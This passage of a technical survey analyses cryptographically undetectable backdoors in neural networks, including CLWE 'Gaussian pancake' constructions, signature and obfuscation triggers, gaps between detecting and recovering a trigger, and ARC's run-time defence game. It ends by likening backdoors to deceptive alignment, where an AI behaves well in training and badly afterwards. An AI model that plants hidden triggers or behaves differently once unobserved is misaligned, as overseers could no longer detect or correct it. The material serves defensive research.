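where w is a secret direction of length 1, e is Gaussian noise of width β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. Under the null distribution, z is uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to y. In the homogeneous version of the problem, the detector sees only vectors for which z is close to a fixed value. Bruna and colleagues used 0, and the backdoor uses ½.

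These vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to w, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick. In every direction perpendicular to w, the distribution is an ordinary Gaussian. The dictionary is now:

| Homogeneous CLWE | Fourier network |
|---|---|
| One sample | The weights of one hidden neuron |
| Number of samples | Number of hidden neurons |
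| Dimension n | Number of input coordinates the trigger changes |
| Secret direction w, scaled up to length γ | Trigger ω |
| Noise β | How far ⟨g, ω⟩ strays from half-integers |

The attacker hides an n-dimensional CLWE problem in n randomly chosen columns of the weight matrix and fills the other columns with independent Gaussian numbers, so the trigger changes only n of the d coordinates. The theorem allows n to be any fixed root of d, such as √d or ∛d. The trigger's length is 2√n.

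### Why the layers don't show up in averages

A sparse spike changes the variance along the secret direction, whereas the periodic pattern in CLWE leaves the variance and every other low moment (the average of a low power, such as a square or a cube) almost unchanged.

To see why, suppose the layers are infinitely thin. The variance along the secret direction is then a sum of a smooth function over evenly spaced points, whereas for an ordinary Gaussian it is an integral. Sums over a fine grid approximate such integrals extremely well. If the layers are 2 apart, the variance is 1.14 instead of 1. If they are 1 apart, it exceeds 1 by only 2 × 10⁻⁷, and if they are ½ apart, by about 2 × 10⁻³². The error shrinks roughly as exp(−2π²γ²).

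With n = 64 and γ = 2√64 = 16, the layers are 1/16 apart, and the variance differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²¹⁹⁰. Even someone who already knew the secret direction would see no change in the average of any polynomial of degree below around (2πγ)², or about 10,000.

Tests based on the covariance matrix, including its eigenvalues, therefore have almost no signal to detect. Bruna and colleagues point out that the covariance matrix does eventually reveal the secret, but in time exp(γ²), which is about 10¹¹¹ for γ = 16. A detector also can't collect more samples than the network has neurons. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes another slow method, which fits a polynomial of degree proportional to γ², matching the degree at which the pattern becomes visible.

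Hidden averages alone are weak evidence of hardness for an algebraic secret like this one, so the argument for hardness depends on the link to worst-case lattice problems. Bruna and colleagues proved that link for CLWE when γ is at least 2√n and the ratio γ/β grows no faster than a power of n. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) adds a reduction from the older, discrete version of the problem. This also gives CLWE a guarantee based on classical algorithms, so the guarantee no longer depends entirely on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers.

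### What the theorems rule out

If the assumptions hold, no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish these backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. This covers spectral tests, statistical tests on individual weights, neural networks trained to spot tampering, and methods not yet invented.

The theorem for the Fourier network is stronger than the one for the ReLU network. Under the lattice assumption, a detector's advantage on the Fourier network is negligible, so inspecting any polynomial number of networks from the same supplier doesn't help. For the ReLU network, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes, the advantage tends to zero but isn't negligible. Each extra ReLU neuron is also another sample of the same spike, and the spike strength at which the fast tests start to work falls as 1/√t, where t is the width. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the strength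 of the spike an attacker can hide. CLWE is hard for any polynomial number of samples, so the Fourier network can be much wider without becoming easier to check, at least asymptotically.

The client can also get around both theorems in several ways, most directly by supplying the random numbers. The attacker tampers only with these numbers, so a trainer who must use the client's numbers and prove that every later step followed the recipe has nowhere to plant the secret. A proof of the later steps alone isn't enough, because a trainer who plants the backdoor still follows them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two alternatives: the trainer could prove that the numbers came from the right distribution, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. All of these schemes require considerably more work from the trainer than ordinary training. They also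 assume that the client knows which training method to ask for, and a client who is paying for expertise may not.

The theorems also don't rule out slow tests. With enough neurons, a search over possible secret directions would find the right one, and the theorems don't limit how fast such a search can be on a network of a given size. They also assume that the defender sees only the network and its training data. In both constructions, the trigger adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

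Finally, the theorems cover only these training methods. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, both networks have a single hidden layer.

### A layer of 4,096 neurons

A ReLU layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights. If the secret direction has 16 non-zero coordinates and the spike strength is 0.36, then, leaving out constants, that strength is inside the gap from 0.18 to 0.72 calculated earlier.

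The theorem implies that a fast detector's advantage tends to zero along a sequence of ever larger networks, but this layer's weights don't determine which sequence it belongs to. Since 16 is the cube root of 4,096, the layer could belong to a sequence in which k is always the cube root of d, where detection is believed to be hard for weak enough spikes. It could equally belong to a sequence in which k is always 16, where detection would count as easy because trying every set of 16 coordinates would take polynomial time.

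To learn about this particular layer, we have to calculate how well specific tests do. One very simple test sums the squares of all the weights. The spike raises the expected sum by 4,096 × 0.36, or about 1,475, and the standard deviation is about 5,790, so the test's advantage is about 0.10. That is too small to be useful for judging one network, but summing over a hundred networks from the same supplier, each with its own secret, raises the advantage to about 0.80.

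Better polynomials don't help much. The two families of patterns from the low-degree calculation give an excess of about 0.12, so the best polynomial built from them shifts by about a third of a standard deviation. But by the earlier estimate, again leaving out constants, trying every set of four coordinates detects a spike of this strength in about a day, so this layer could pass every quick check and still fail this slower one.

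The evidence for hardness from planted clique is also weaker than the theorem suggests, because a spike with 16 non-zero coordinates is not sparse enough for Brennan and Bresler's main reduction at this width.

For a Fourier network with 4,096 inputs, adding up the squares doesn't reveal the pattern even over a huge number of networks, because the pattern hardly changes the variance. The weakness is that the hidden problem is small. A trigger that changes 64 coordinates has length 16, and the proof ties detecting it to lattice problems in 64 dimensions. A trigger that changes only 16 coordinates has length 8, but the lattice problems then have just 16 dimensions and are easy. The smallest version of the encryption standard ML-KEM uses lattices with hundreds of dimensions. A detector would also have to find which coordinates contain the secret, which could make detection much harder, but the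 proof doesn't account for this.

### An implementation from September 2026

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier network with ordinary scientific software and found that the attack doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. In their main test, the network has 64 inputs and 1,200 neurons, and the secret involves 10 of the inputs.

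The backdoored network classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. Adding the real key changed the classification of 86.9 per cent of inputs, below the near-certainty that the theorem guarantees. The researchers traced the shortfall to values of ⟨g, ω⟩ that were not close enough to half-integers. With values closer to half-integers, the rate rose to 99.8 per cent.

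A random vector of the same kind changed about 49 per cent of classifications, so someone without the key can flip about half of all decisions with one random change, and most of the rest with a few more tries. Bogdanov and colleagues make the related criticism that, by their measure of strength, an outsider can do better than the key's owner.

Collins and colleagues then ran six tests for differences between the clean and backdoored networks. Three examined the weights, two by checking whether they looked Gaussian and one by looking for unusually large eigenvalues. The other three compared the networks' outputs. None of the six found a significant difference. The team repeated one weight test and one output test at ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and up to 40 of them involved in the secret, and again found no significant difference.

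These results show that the construction behaves as designed, but they are very weak evidence that it is hard to detect. With 10 secret coordinates, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³³⁹, so tests of single weights and eigenvalues would find no difference whether or not a better test could easily find the secret. The team also compared two clean networks to check the tests' sensitivity and found no difference either, but this comparison measures how often the tests raise false alarms. Checking whether they can detect tampering would require a network with a known, detectable change.

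The networks are also very small. There are about 1.5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 64, and lattice problems in 10 dimensions take an ordinary computer almost no time. A lattice attack on these weights would be a much more informative test, and it might well succeed. Collins and colleagues didn't try one, and they warn that their results don't show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful.

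## Knowing that a model is tampered with and finding the trigger

The theorems about the ReLU and Fourier networks concern deciding whether a network has a backdoor. A defender may also want to find the trigger, to see what it does or to show a supplier that it exists. Finding the trigger can be far harder than deciding whether one exists. The reverse can also be true. In one of the networks below, a defender with unlimited computing time could find a working trigger but still couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered with the weights.

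### A planted block that is easy to detect and hard to find

The planted submatrix problem is a simple example of the difference. The data are a symmetric n × n table of Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Under the null distribution, every entry has mean zero. Under the planted distribution, every entry whose row and column both belong to a secret set of k indices has mean λ. Suppose n is a million, k is 10,000 and λ is 0.05.

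Adding up the table is enough to detect the block. Planting raises the sum of the entries above the diagonal by 2.5 million, and the sum's standard deviation is about 707,000, so the test has an advantage of about 0.92. But this increase doesn't depend on where the block is, so finding the block requires a quantity that differs between rows. The sum of a secret row rises by 500, but its standard deviation is 1,000 and there are 99 times as many other rows, so most of the highest row sums come from outside the block. The leading eigenvector doesn't help either, because it is informative about the block only when λk is above √n, which here means λ above 0.1.

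Leaving out constants, summing the table detects the block when λ is at least n/k² = 0.01, while the known fast methods for finding the block work when λ is at least √n/k = 0.1. By a rough calculation, an exhaustive search over sets of 10,000 rows could find it at λ = 0.05.

The same two thresholds apply to the earlier problem of finding a set of vertices with slightly more edges among them, if λ² is replaced by (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the chance of an edge inside the set and q the chance elsewhere. *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023) finds a gap between detection and recovery only when the set has more than about √n vertices. For smaller sets, low-degree polynomials fail at detection at the same point where a known recovery algorithm stops working. This range includes planted cliques smaller than √n, for which detection and recovery are equally hard.

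The gap also appears in structures other than blocks. *Detection-Recovery Gap for Planted Dense Cycles* (Mao, Wein and Zhang, 2023) studies graphs whose vertices have a secret circular order, with extra edges between vertices that are close together on the circle. For a million vertices, detection is easy and recovery is hard for low-degree polynomials when the largest distance that counts as close is well above 32 and well below 1,000.

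### Lower bounds for recovery

The low-degree advantage can't show that recovery is hard when detection is easy, because it is already large. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, replaced it with a measure of how well a polynomial can guess the secret. Let x be 1 if the first row belongs to the block and 0 if it doesn't. The degree-D minimum mean squared error is the smallest possible average of

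(f(Y) − x)²

over all polynomials f of degree at most D in the table Y. One row is enough, because all rows are alike before the secret is drawn. If the secret is a direction that could equally well be v or −v, as in sparse PCA, the polynomial has to guess the product of two coordinates instead.

The benchmark is a polynomial whose output is ρ = k/n, the fraction of rows in the block, regardless of the data. Its error is ρ − ρ², or 0.0099 in the example. Schramm and Wein prove that if λ is below √n/k by a factor of some power of n, no polynomial of degree up to a small power of n has noticeably lower error than this constant. A polynomial of constant degree identifies the whole block if λ is above √n/k by a factor of some power of n. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) sharpens such results in four models so that the bounds match the suspected limits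 of fast algorithms, including the constants.

This measure averages only over planted data, with no null distribution. That makes the calculation harder, because planted entries depend on one another and the convenient orthonormal polynomials are no longer available. An earlier proposal kept those polynomials by scaling f according to its size on null data. Schramm and Wein show that this scaling gives the wrong threshold when there is a gap between detection and recovery. A polynomial that is much larger on planted data than on null data scores very highly, even if it contains no information about the block's position, so the earlier measure tracks detection.

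A harder null distribution narrows the gap between detection and recovery but doesn't remove it. If the null data have the same means and covariances as the planted data, the total no longer distinguishes them, but a fast test still works above about (√n/k)^(4/3). In the example, that is 0.046, which is still below the recovery threshold of 0.1.

Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, give a different kind of evidence that finding a planted dense subgraph can be hard even when detecting one is easy. Reductions from planted clique normally show that a detection problem is hard, so they don't apply directly here. But a recovery algorithm only has to work on planted graphs, so Bresler and Jiang can change the null distribution to random graphs with the same average number of edges as the planted ones. A fast recovery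 algorithm would then give a fast test for telling the two kinds of graph apart, because we could run it and check whether the vertices it returns are unusually well connected. They show that this test would also solve a version of planted clique in which the vertices come in k known groups and the clique has one vertex in each. The argument covers only part of the conjectured gap.

Even for planted clique, the proof of the 2 log₂ n limit covers only detection. Wein doesn't know of a proof of the same limit for recovery, although it is expected to hold.

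### Predicting the gap from the detection calculation

Bounding the mean squared error usually takes long calculations specific to one model. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, 2026) instead predicts the gap from the ordinary low-degree advantage. The idea is that someone who has found the block can be far more certain that it exists than someone who has only added up the table. In the example, the sum is 3.5 standard deviations too high over the whole table and about 354 over the correct block alone.

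The argument turns a recovery algorithm into a test:

1. Use extra random noise to split the table into two noisier tables whose noise is independent.
2. Run the recovery algorithm on one of them.
3. Add up the entries of the other table in the places where the algorithm located the block, and raise an alarm if the total is large.

On null data, the second table is independent of the reported location, so a large total is very unlikely. The false alarm rate is at most e^(−cλ²k²) for some constant c, and λ²k² is 250,000 in the example. By comparison, the test that sums the whole table has a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent.

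Suppose the squared low-degree advantage is at most Δ, which may be large. Consider a collection of many more than Δ tables, of which either none or one is planted. The other tables dilute the planted one so much that low-degree polynomials have almost no advantage on the whole collection. According to the low-degree conjecture, no fast test should then do noticeably better than guessing. But a fast test whose false alarms are much rarer than one in Δ could check every table in turn and find the planted one. So if the conjecture holds for such collections, no such test exists, and therefore no fast recovery algorithm does either.

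For the planted submatrix problem below the recovery threshold, Li concludes that recovering even a constant share of the signal takes about exp(1/λ²) steps, ignoring lower-order factors in the exponent. When λ is 0.05, that is e⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁴ steps. The best known algorithms take about this long whenever recovery is possible. The method also gives new predictions for problems where nobody had bounded the mean squared error, such as finding communities from several related graphs.

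Li's result is easier to extend than Schramm and Wein's theorem, which is about polynomials, but it covers all algorithms only if the low-degree conjecture holds for the diluted problem. The known counterexamples to the conjecture are weak evidence that it fails for this problem, for the same reasons as with planted clique.

### A visible signature check with no findable trigger

Similarly, an inspector may notice the bolted-on backdoor from the first section without being able to work out its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues build such a backdoor from digital signatures.

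A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no fast algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even when given signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs at least the assumption that one-way functions exist.

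The attacker attaches a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. The theorem guarantees that, for every training procedure, no fast algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if it can read all the weights. This is because the two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature.

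In the warm-up construction, the override depends on a fixed secret pattern written into the weights, so an inspector who notices the extra module can read off the trigger. With signatures, the weights contain only the public key, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to make one.

Even if an inspector can't find the trigger, they may be able to tell that the model is backdoored. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check, and they say that an inspector may be able to spot it. They do show that a network can carry out certain lattice-based checks in four layers, so adding one to a network of four or more layers doesn't make it deeper. That may make the check less conspicuous, but they don't prove that it is hidden. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a later construction for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Here too, no fast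 algorithm can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the backdoor isn't fully hidden from someone who reads them.

The signature-based backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares two outsiders who both have the model, one of whom can also ask the owner to add the trigger to any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help only negligibly raises the chance of producing a new pair, meaning an input and a slightly changed version that the model classifies differently. Reusing one of the owner's triggered inputs doesn't count. The definition needs the comparison because many classifiers misclassify some inputs after a small change even if nobody planted a backdoor. The Fourier network fails this test, since seeing a single input with and without the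 trigger reveals the key.

A scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger will therefore fail on such a model, but inspecting the architecture may reveal the tampering. A defender can then reject the model without knowing the trigger.

### Weights that are almost the same with and without tampering

Bogdanov and colleagues prove something close to the reverse. In their networks, no detector can reliably decide whether someone tampered with the weights, however long it runs. The networks must meet three constraints:

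- The first layer is a matrix of independent Gaussian weights that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so two points that are close together stay close and two points that are far apart stay far apart, up to a limited distortion.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness values of pixels.

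The secret is a list z of n signs, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps almost exactly to zero. The owner can therefore add z to any input to get a different input with nearly the same output. Such a pair of inputs is called a collision. In a system that compares images, for example, this could make two different images count as a match.

The disguise is nearly perfect because honest matrices have such lists too. There are 2ⁿ lists of signs and only m numbers to bring close to zero, so when n is much larger than m, many lists do this by chance. The attacker chooses a list first and then draws a random matrix that fits it. Compared with honest sampling, this makes a matrix more likely in proportion to N, the number of lists it maps close enough to zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore N divided by its average, as with the count of cliques in planted clique. Here, though, N varies little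 relative to its average from one honest matrix to the next, so the ratio is nearly always close to 1.

Suppose n = 10,000 and m = 100. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is at most √(m/n) = 0.1. Including the logarithmic factor raises this bound to about 0.2. No detector's advantage can exceed the total variation distance.

A very fast test, summing the squared weights, comes close to this limit. Fitting the matrix to z removes nearly all the variation along one direction in each of the 100 rows, which lowers the expected sum from 1,000,000 to about 999,900. The standard deviation is about 1,414, so the test has an advantage of only 0.03. But a buyer with 1,000 networks from the same supplier, each with its own secret, could add their sums together and get an advantage of about 0.74. Unlike the guarantee for the Fourier network, this one covers slow detectors,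 but it allows an advantage that isn't negligible. As with the planted block, knowing the sum doesn't help the buyer find z.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that finding a collision without z is hard for fast algorithms, assuming the hardness of learning with errors, the discrete relative of CLWE. That hardness follows from the hardness of worst-case lattice problems. Because the later layers preserve distances, two inputs with nearly equal outputs must already be nearly equal after the first layer. Their difference is then a list of whole numbers that the matrix maps close to zero, and finding such a list for an honest Gaussian matrix is as hard as the lattice problems. Finding a collision is also hard for tampered matrices, because their distribution is close enough to that of honest ones that an algorithm that succeeded on half of the tampered matrices would also succeed on nearly a quarter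 of the honest ones.

With unlimited time, anyone could find a collision by trying every list, even in an honest network. Finding one is therefore almost no evidence of tampering, unlike finding a large clique. Even knowing z in advance doesn't necessarily indicate bad intent, since Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use z to prove who made the model.

The theorem gives an attacker a weaker guarantee at realistic sizes. In a demonstration on small images of clothing, the first layer turns n = 784 pixels into m = 256 numbers. √(m/n) is then 0.57, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fairly good detector, and by a rough calculation the sum of squares alone has an advantage of about 0.16. A much smaller m would make the tampering harder to detect, but the lattice problems get easier as m shrinks, and the theorem doesn't establish that m = 100 is large enough to keep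 them hard.

### Backdoor strength

A hidden key is worth having only if it lets its owner do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this with the backdoor strength. For collisions, it is

(smallest output difference that a fast outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference between the owner's pairs).

A strength above 1 means that the owner's worst collision is better than an outsider's best. In their networks, the strength is at least about 2^(n/m)/√(nm), reduced by any distortion the later layers introduce. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this lower bound is about 10²⁷, ignoring that distortion and smaller factors.

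Such a figure requires very precise weights. The first layer would have to map z to numbers of about 10⁻²⁸, and rounding the weights to the usual 32 bits would change those numbers by around 10⁻⁶. The backdoor would survive but be much weaker.

Bogdanov and colleagues also measured strength in a small experiment with 100 inputs and 30 rows. On a common scale, the planted list gave 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the best list from three simple search algorithms gave 0.13. However, a list as good as the planted one wouldn't exist by chance at this size, so a search given enough time would expose the tampering. Whether a fast test could do so is an open question. A lattice reduction algorithm, tried with up to 50 inputs, also missed the planted list at comparable settings. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make this algorithm fail on larger matrices, but an inspector could use more precise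 arithmetic.

The CLWE backdoor in the Fourier network has a strength below 1. The backdoor's owner wants a small change to the input that flips the classification. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that an outsider without the key can efficiently flip it with a smaller change than the owner's.

One way to do this follows from the network's arithmetic. If the trigger changes 64 coordinates, the key has length 16. Adding a random vector of length 1 shifts each neuron's weighted sum by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 1, a full period of the cosine. That scrambles the cosines almost completely, so the new classification should be close to a coin toss if the classes are balanced. An outsider with a copy of the network can try a few random vectors and keep one that works, which will be a sixteenth as long as the key. The random vectors in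 the test by Collins and colleagues had much the same effect.

The key still has some value that the measure doesn't capture, because the same vector works on nearly every input at the first attempt and its owner doesn't need to run the network to check. But a buyer of the Fourier network has a more basic problem than a hidden key, because outsiders can fool an untampered copy just as easily. For the same reason, an input-flipping vector found by a scanner is no evidence of whether the network was tampered with.

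### Hiding the check with obfuscation

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) achieve both in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no fast test can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

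One backdoor construction assumes that honest suppliers train a network however they like and then obfuscate it before release. The obfuscation converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, rewrites the circuit, and converts it back into a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any such network that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

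Obfuscation alone isn't enough to hide a backdoor, because a backdoored program gives different answers on triggered inputs and so computes a different function. A standard argument in cryptography solves this problem in two steps. The first step adds a check that no input can pass, for example one that expands part of the input into a longer string and compares it with a stored random string. There are so many more long strings than short ones that almost certainly nothing matches, so the check never changes an answer and obfuscation hides it. The second step creates a trigger by replacing the stored string with the expansion of a secret short string. With a suitable expansion method, no fast test can distinguish the new string from a random one, so the network still looks the same.

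The result covers networks of any depth, and Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models, assuming there is a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary text. But it assumes a null distribution in which honest models contain obfuscated circuits too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have reasons to obfuscate their models, such as to protect trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the method is far too inefficient for practical use and that such honest models are contrived. If honest suppliers don't obfuscate, a detector that flags every obfuscated network will catch this backdoor without solving any hard problem, much as a detector of unusual noise could catch the attack on image classifiers. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models.

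### Which job is hard in each case

When tampering is hard to detect, we can conclude that the trigger is also hard to find only if two conditions hold. A proposed trigger must be quick to check, as with planted structures in general. For networks, a fast search must also not find equally good triggers in honest models. The Fourier network meets these conditions for its key but not for input changes in general, so its key is hard to find, although other changes with the same effect are easy to find.

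In the table, "hard" means that no fast algorithm succeeds if the relevant assumption holds. The last column applies to a defender who has seen inputs both with and without the trigger.

| Case | Deciding whether something was planted | Finding it | Finding it after seeing it used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted clique well below √n | Hard | Hard | Not applicable |
| Planted submatrix with λ between n/k² and √n/k | Easy | Hard | Not applicable |
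| Signature check added to a classifier | Hard by queries alone, probably easy from the weights | Hard | Hard |
| Fourier network with a CLWE secret | Hard | Hard for the key, easy for another change with the same effect | Easy |
| Compressing Gaussian first layer | Impossible beyond an advantage of about √(m/n) | Hard, but possible with unlimited time | Easy |
| Obfuscated network | Hard if honest networks are obfuscated too | Hard | Hard |

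## Flagging or disarming a trigger while the model runs

A defender who checks each input as it arrives only has to decide whether to trust the model's answer to that input, whereas a detector that works from the model's weights has to find one odd behaviour among all possible inputs. For example, no fast algorithm can find an input that passes the signature check from the previous section, but anyone monitoring that part of the network will notice when the attacker submits one, because ordinary inputs practically never pass.

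The theorems about undetectable backdoors don't rule out flagging or disarming a trigger while the model runs, because the detector in those theorems is never given a triggered input. But the defender has to test every input before acting on the model's answer, and may learn nothing until someone uses the trigger.

### A game with a random trigger

Much of the theory comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu describe the task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

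1. The attacker, who knows how the defender will test, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain size.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
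4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, and wins by correctly identifying the case. Winning 98.5 per cent of games is equivalent to a distinguishing advantage of 0.97.

The order of the moves matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing f could defeat the defender even when every function in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that outputs yes only on the trigger and an f* that outputs yes only on some other random input, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. In both cases the defender would get a function with its one yes in a random place, plus an unrelated input, and could only guess. In the correct order, f outputs yes somewhere other than the trigger, so the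 attacker has to move the yes to the trigger, and the defender can raise an alarm whenever the output is yes.

The random draw fits a supplier who wants a particular customer's loan approved and cannot control what is on the form. It fits less well if the attacker can design the trigger.

### Getting a second opinion

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number d for which functions in the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2ᵈ possible yes-or-no patterns. For example, the class of functions that output yes for every number above some threshold and no for the rest has VC dimension 1. These functions can give either answer on any single number, but none outputs yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one.

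With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender uses the function to label a batch of random inputs, predicts the answer on the suspicious input from those labels alone, and repeats this with fresh batches. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. A classical prediction method that uses m − 1 labels is wrong with probability at most d/m, so larger batches give better predictions, but they are also more likely to include an altered input, which could mislead the prediction. With about 1/(5ε) inputs per batch, each batch has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no altered input, and the majority vote compensates for the batches that do contain one.

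To show that this is nearly the best possible, Christiano and colleagues take d inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of outputs. One input is very common, and each of the others has probability ε. The original function's outputs on the rare inputs are chosen at random, and the attacker flips the output on the trigger. The outputs still look random after the flip, so the defender can only guess when the trigger is one of the rare inputs.

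Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each batch then has 200,000 inputs, and a single prediction from clean labels is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time. The proof limits false alarms to 1 per cent and missed triggers to 2 per cent, plus less than 0.005 per cent if the defender takes 2,000 votes. The defender therefore wins about 98.5 per cent of games or more, after running the function on 400 million inputs. Other values of ε give:

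| Altered share of inputs ε | Defender can win at least | No defender can win more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | About 50% |

A companion post, the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, estimates a neural network's VC dimension as roughly its number of weights. For a billion weights, the guarantee beats guessing only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A six-digit pattern that one loan application in a million matches by accident is far too common to meet this condition, but a pattern with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸ is easily rare enough. The bound is pessimistic, because networks usually learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, and the defence works better when learning takes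 fewer examples.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that picks a random function from the class instead of relearning the one under test. The choice favours functions close to the one under test, and the defender compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The attacker has little influence over the choice because a small alteration barely changes which functions are close. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and a defender might approximate the method by adding random noise to a network's weights.

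### Fast defenders

The prediction method behind the main theorem takes exponential time, but a fast learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can turn random labelled examples into an accurate predictor, for any function in the class and any distribution of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, meaning a polynomial-time defender can win with any chosen probability below 1, provided ε is below the inverse of some polynomial. The defender uses the suspect function only to label examples and never looks at its weights, so hiding a secret in the weights doesn't help the attacker.

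The reverse is false, at least if functions can consult a shared table of random bits. No fast algorithm can learn a class of functions with unrelated random answers. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm.

Fast defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute roughly anything neural networks can. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique from the previous section that makes programs computing the same function impossible to tell apart. The original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer on every other input and reveals nothing about the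 answer on the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result.

No fast defender can detect the wrong answer. If the attacker had written in the right answer instead, the program would compute exactly the original function, so obfuscation would hide the change. The punctured key reveals nothing about the right answer, so a fast defender can't tell when the wrong one replaces it.

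A defender with enough computing time would win this game easily. If every circuit has a description of a million bits, the VC dimension d is at most a million. With 100-bit inputs, the attacker alters a fraction ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of them, so dε is below 10⁻²⁴. This is a statistical-computational gap like the one in planted clique, except that the defender already has the trigger. But the gap is a worst case, because the attacker also chooses the original function, and honest training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function.

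For small decision trees, defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the distinct bits the tree checks on the suspicious input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target of winning 99 per cent of games, the limit is 16 bits. Fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs reach any given leaf that takes at least 17 checks to reach. With at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1 per cent of random inputs reach such leaves, so false alarms are rare.

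Suppose the attacker changes the tree's output on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the paths to those leaves must together check at least 34 bits. The original tree's path nearly always checks at most 16, so the altered tree's path nearly always checks at least 18, enough to raise an alarm. The whole test takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone.

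### Did the answer arise for the usual reasons?

The tree test examines how the function reached its answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do the same for neural networks, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same, but the model reaches it differently. Similarly, a loan classifier might usually approve applications because of income, but approve a triggered one because of its digits.

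Flagging or disarming a trigger while the model runs may be feasible because the trigger has to activate something that is inactive on most inputs. This approach might also work when comparing the model with a newly trained one doesn't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once there are signs that training is over. That kind of trigger isn't chosen at random, and ARC points out that a newly trained model might develop the same problem as the first one.

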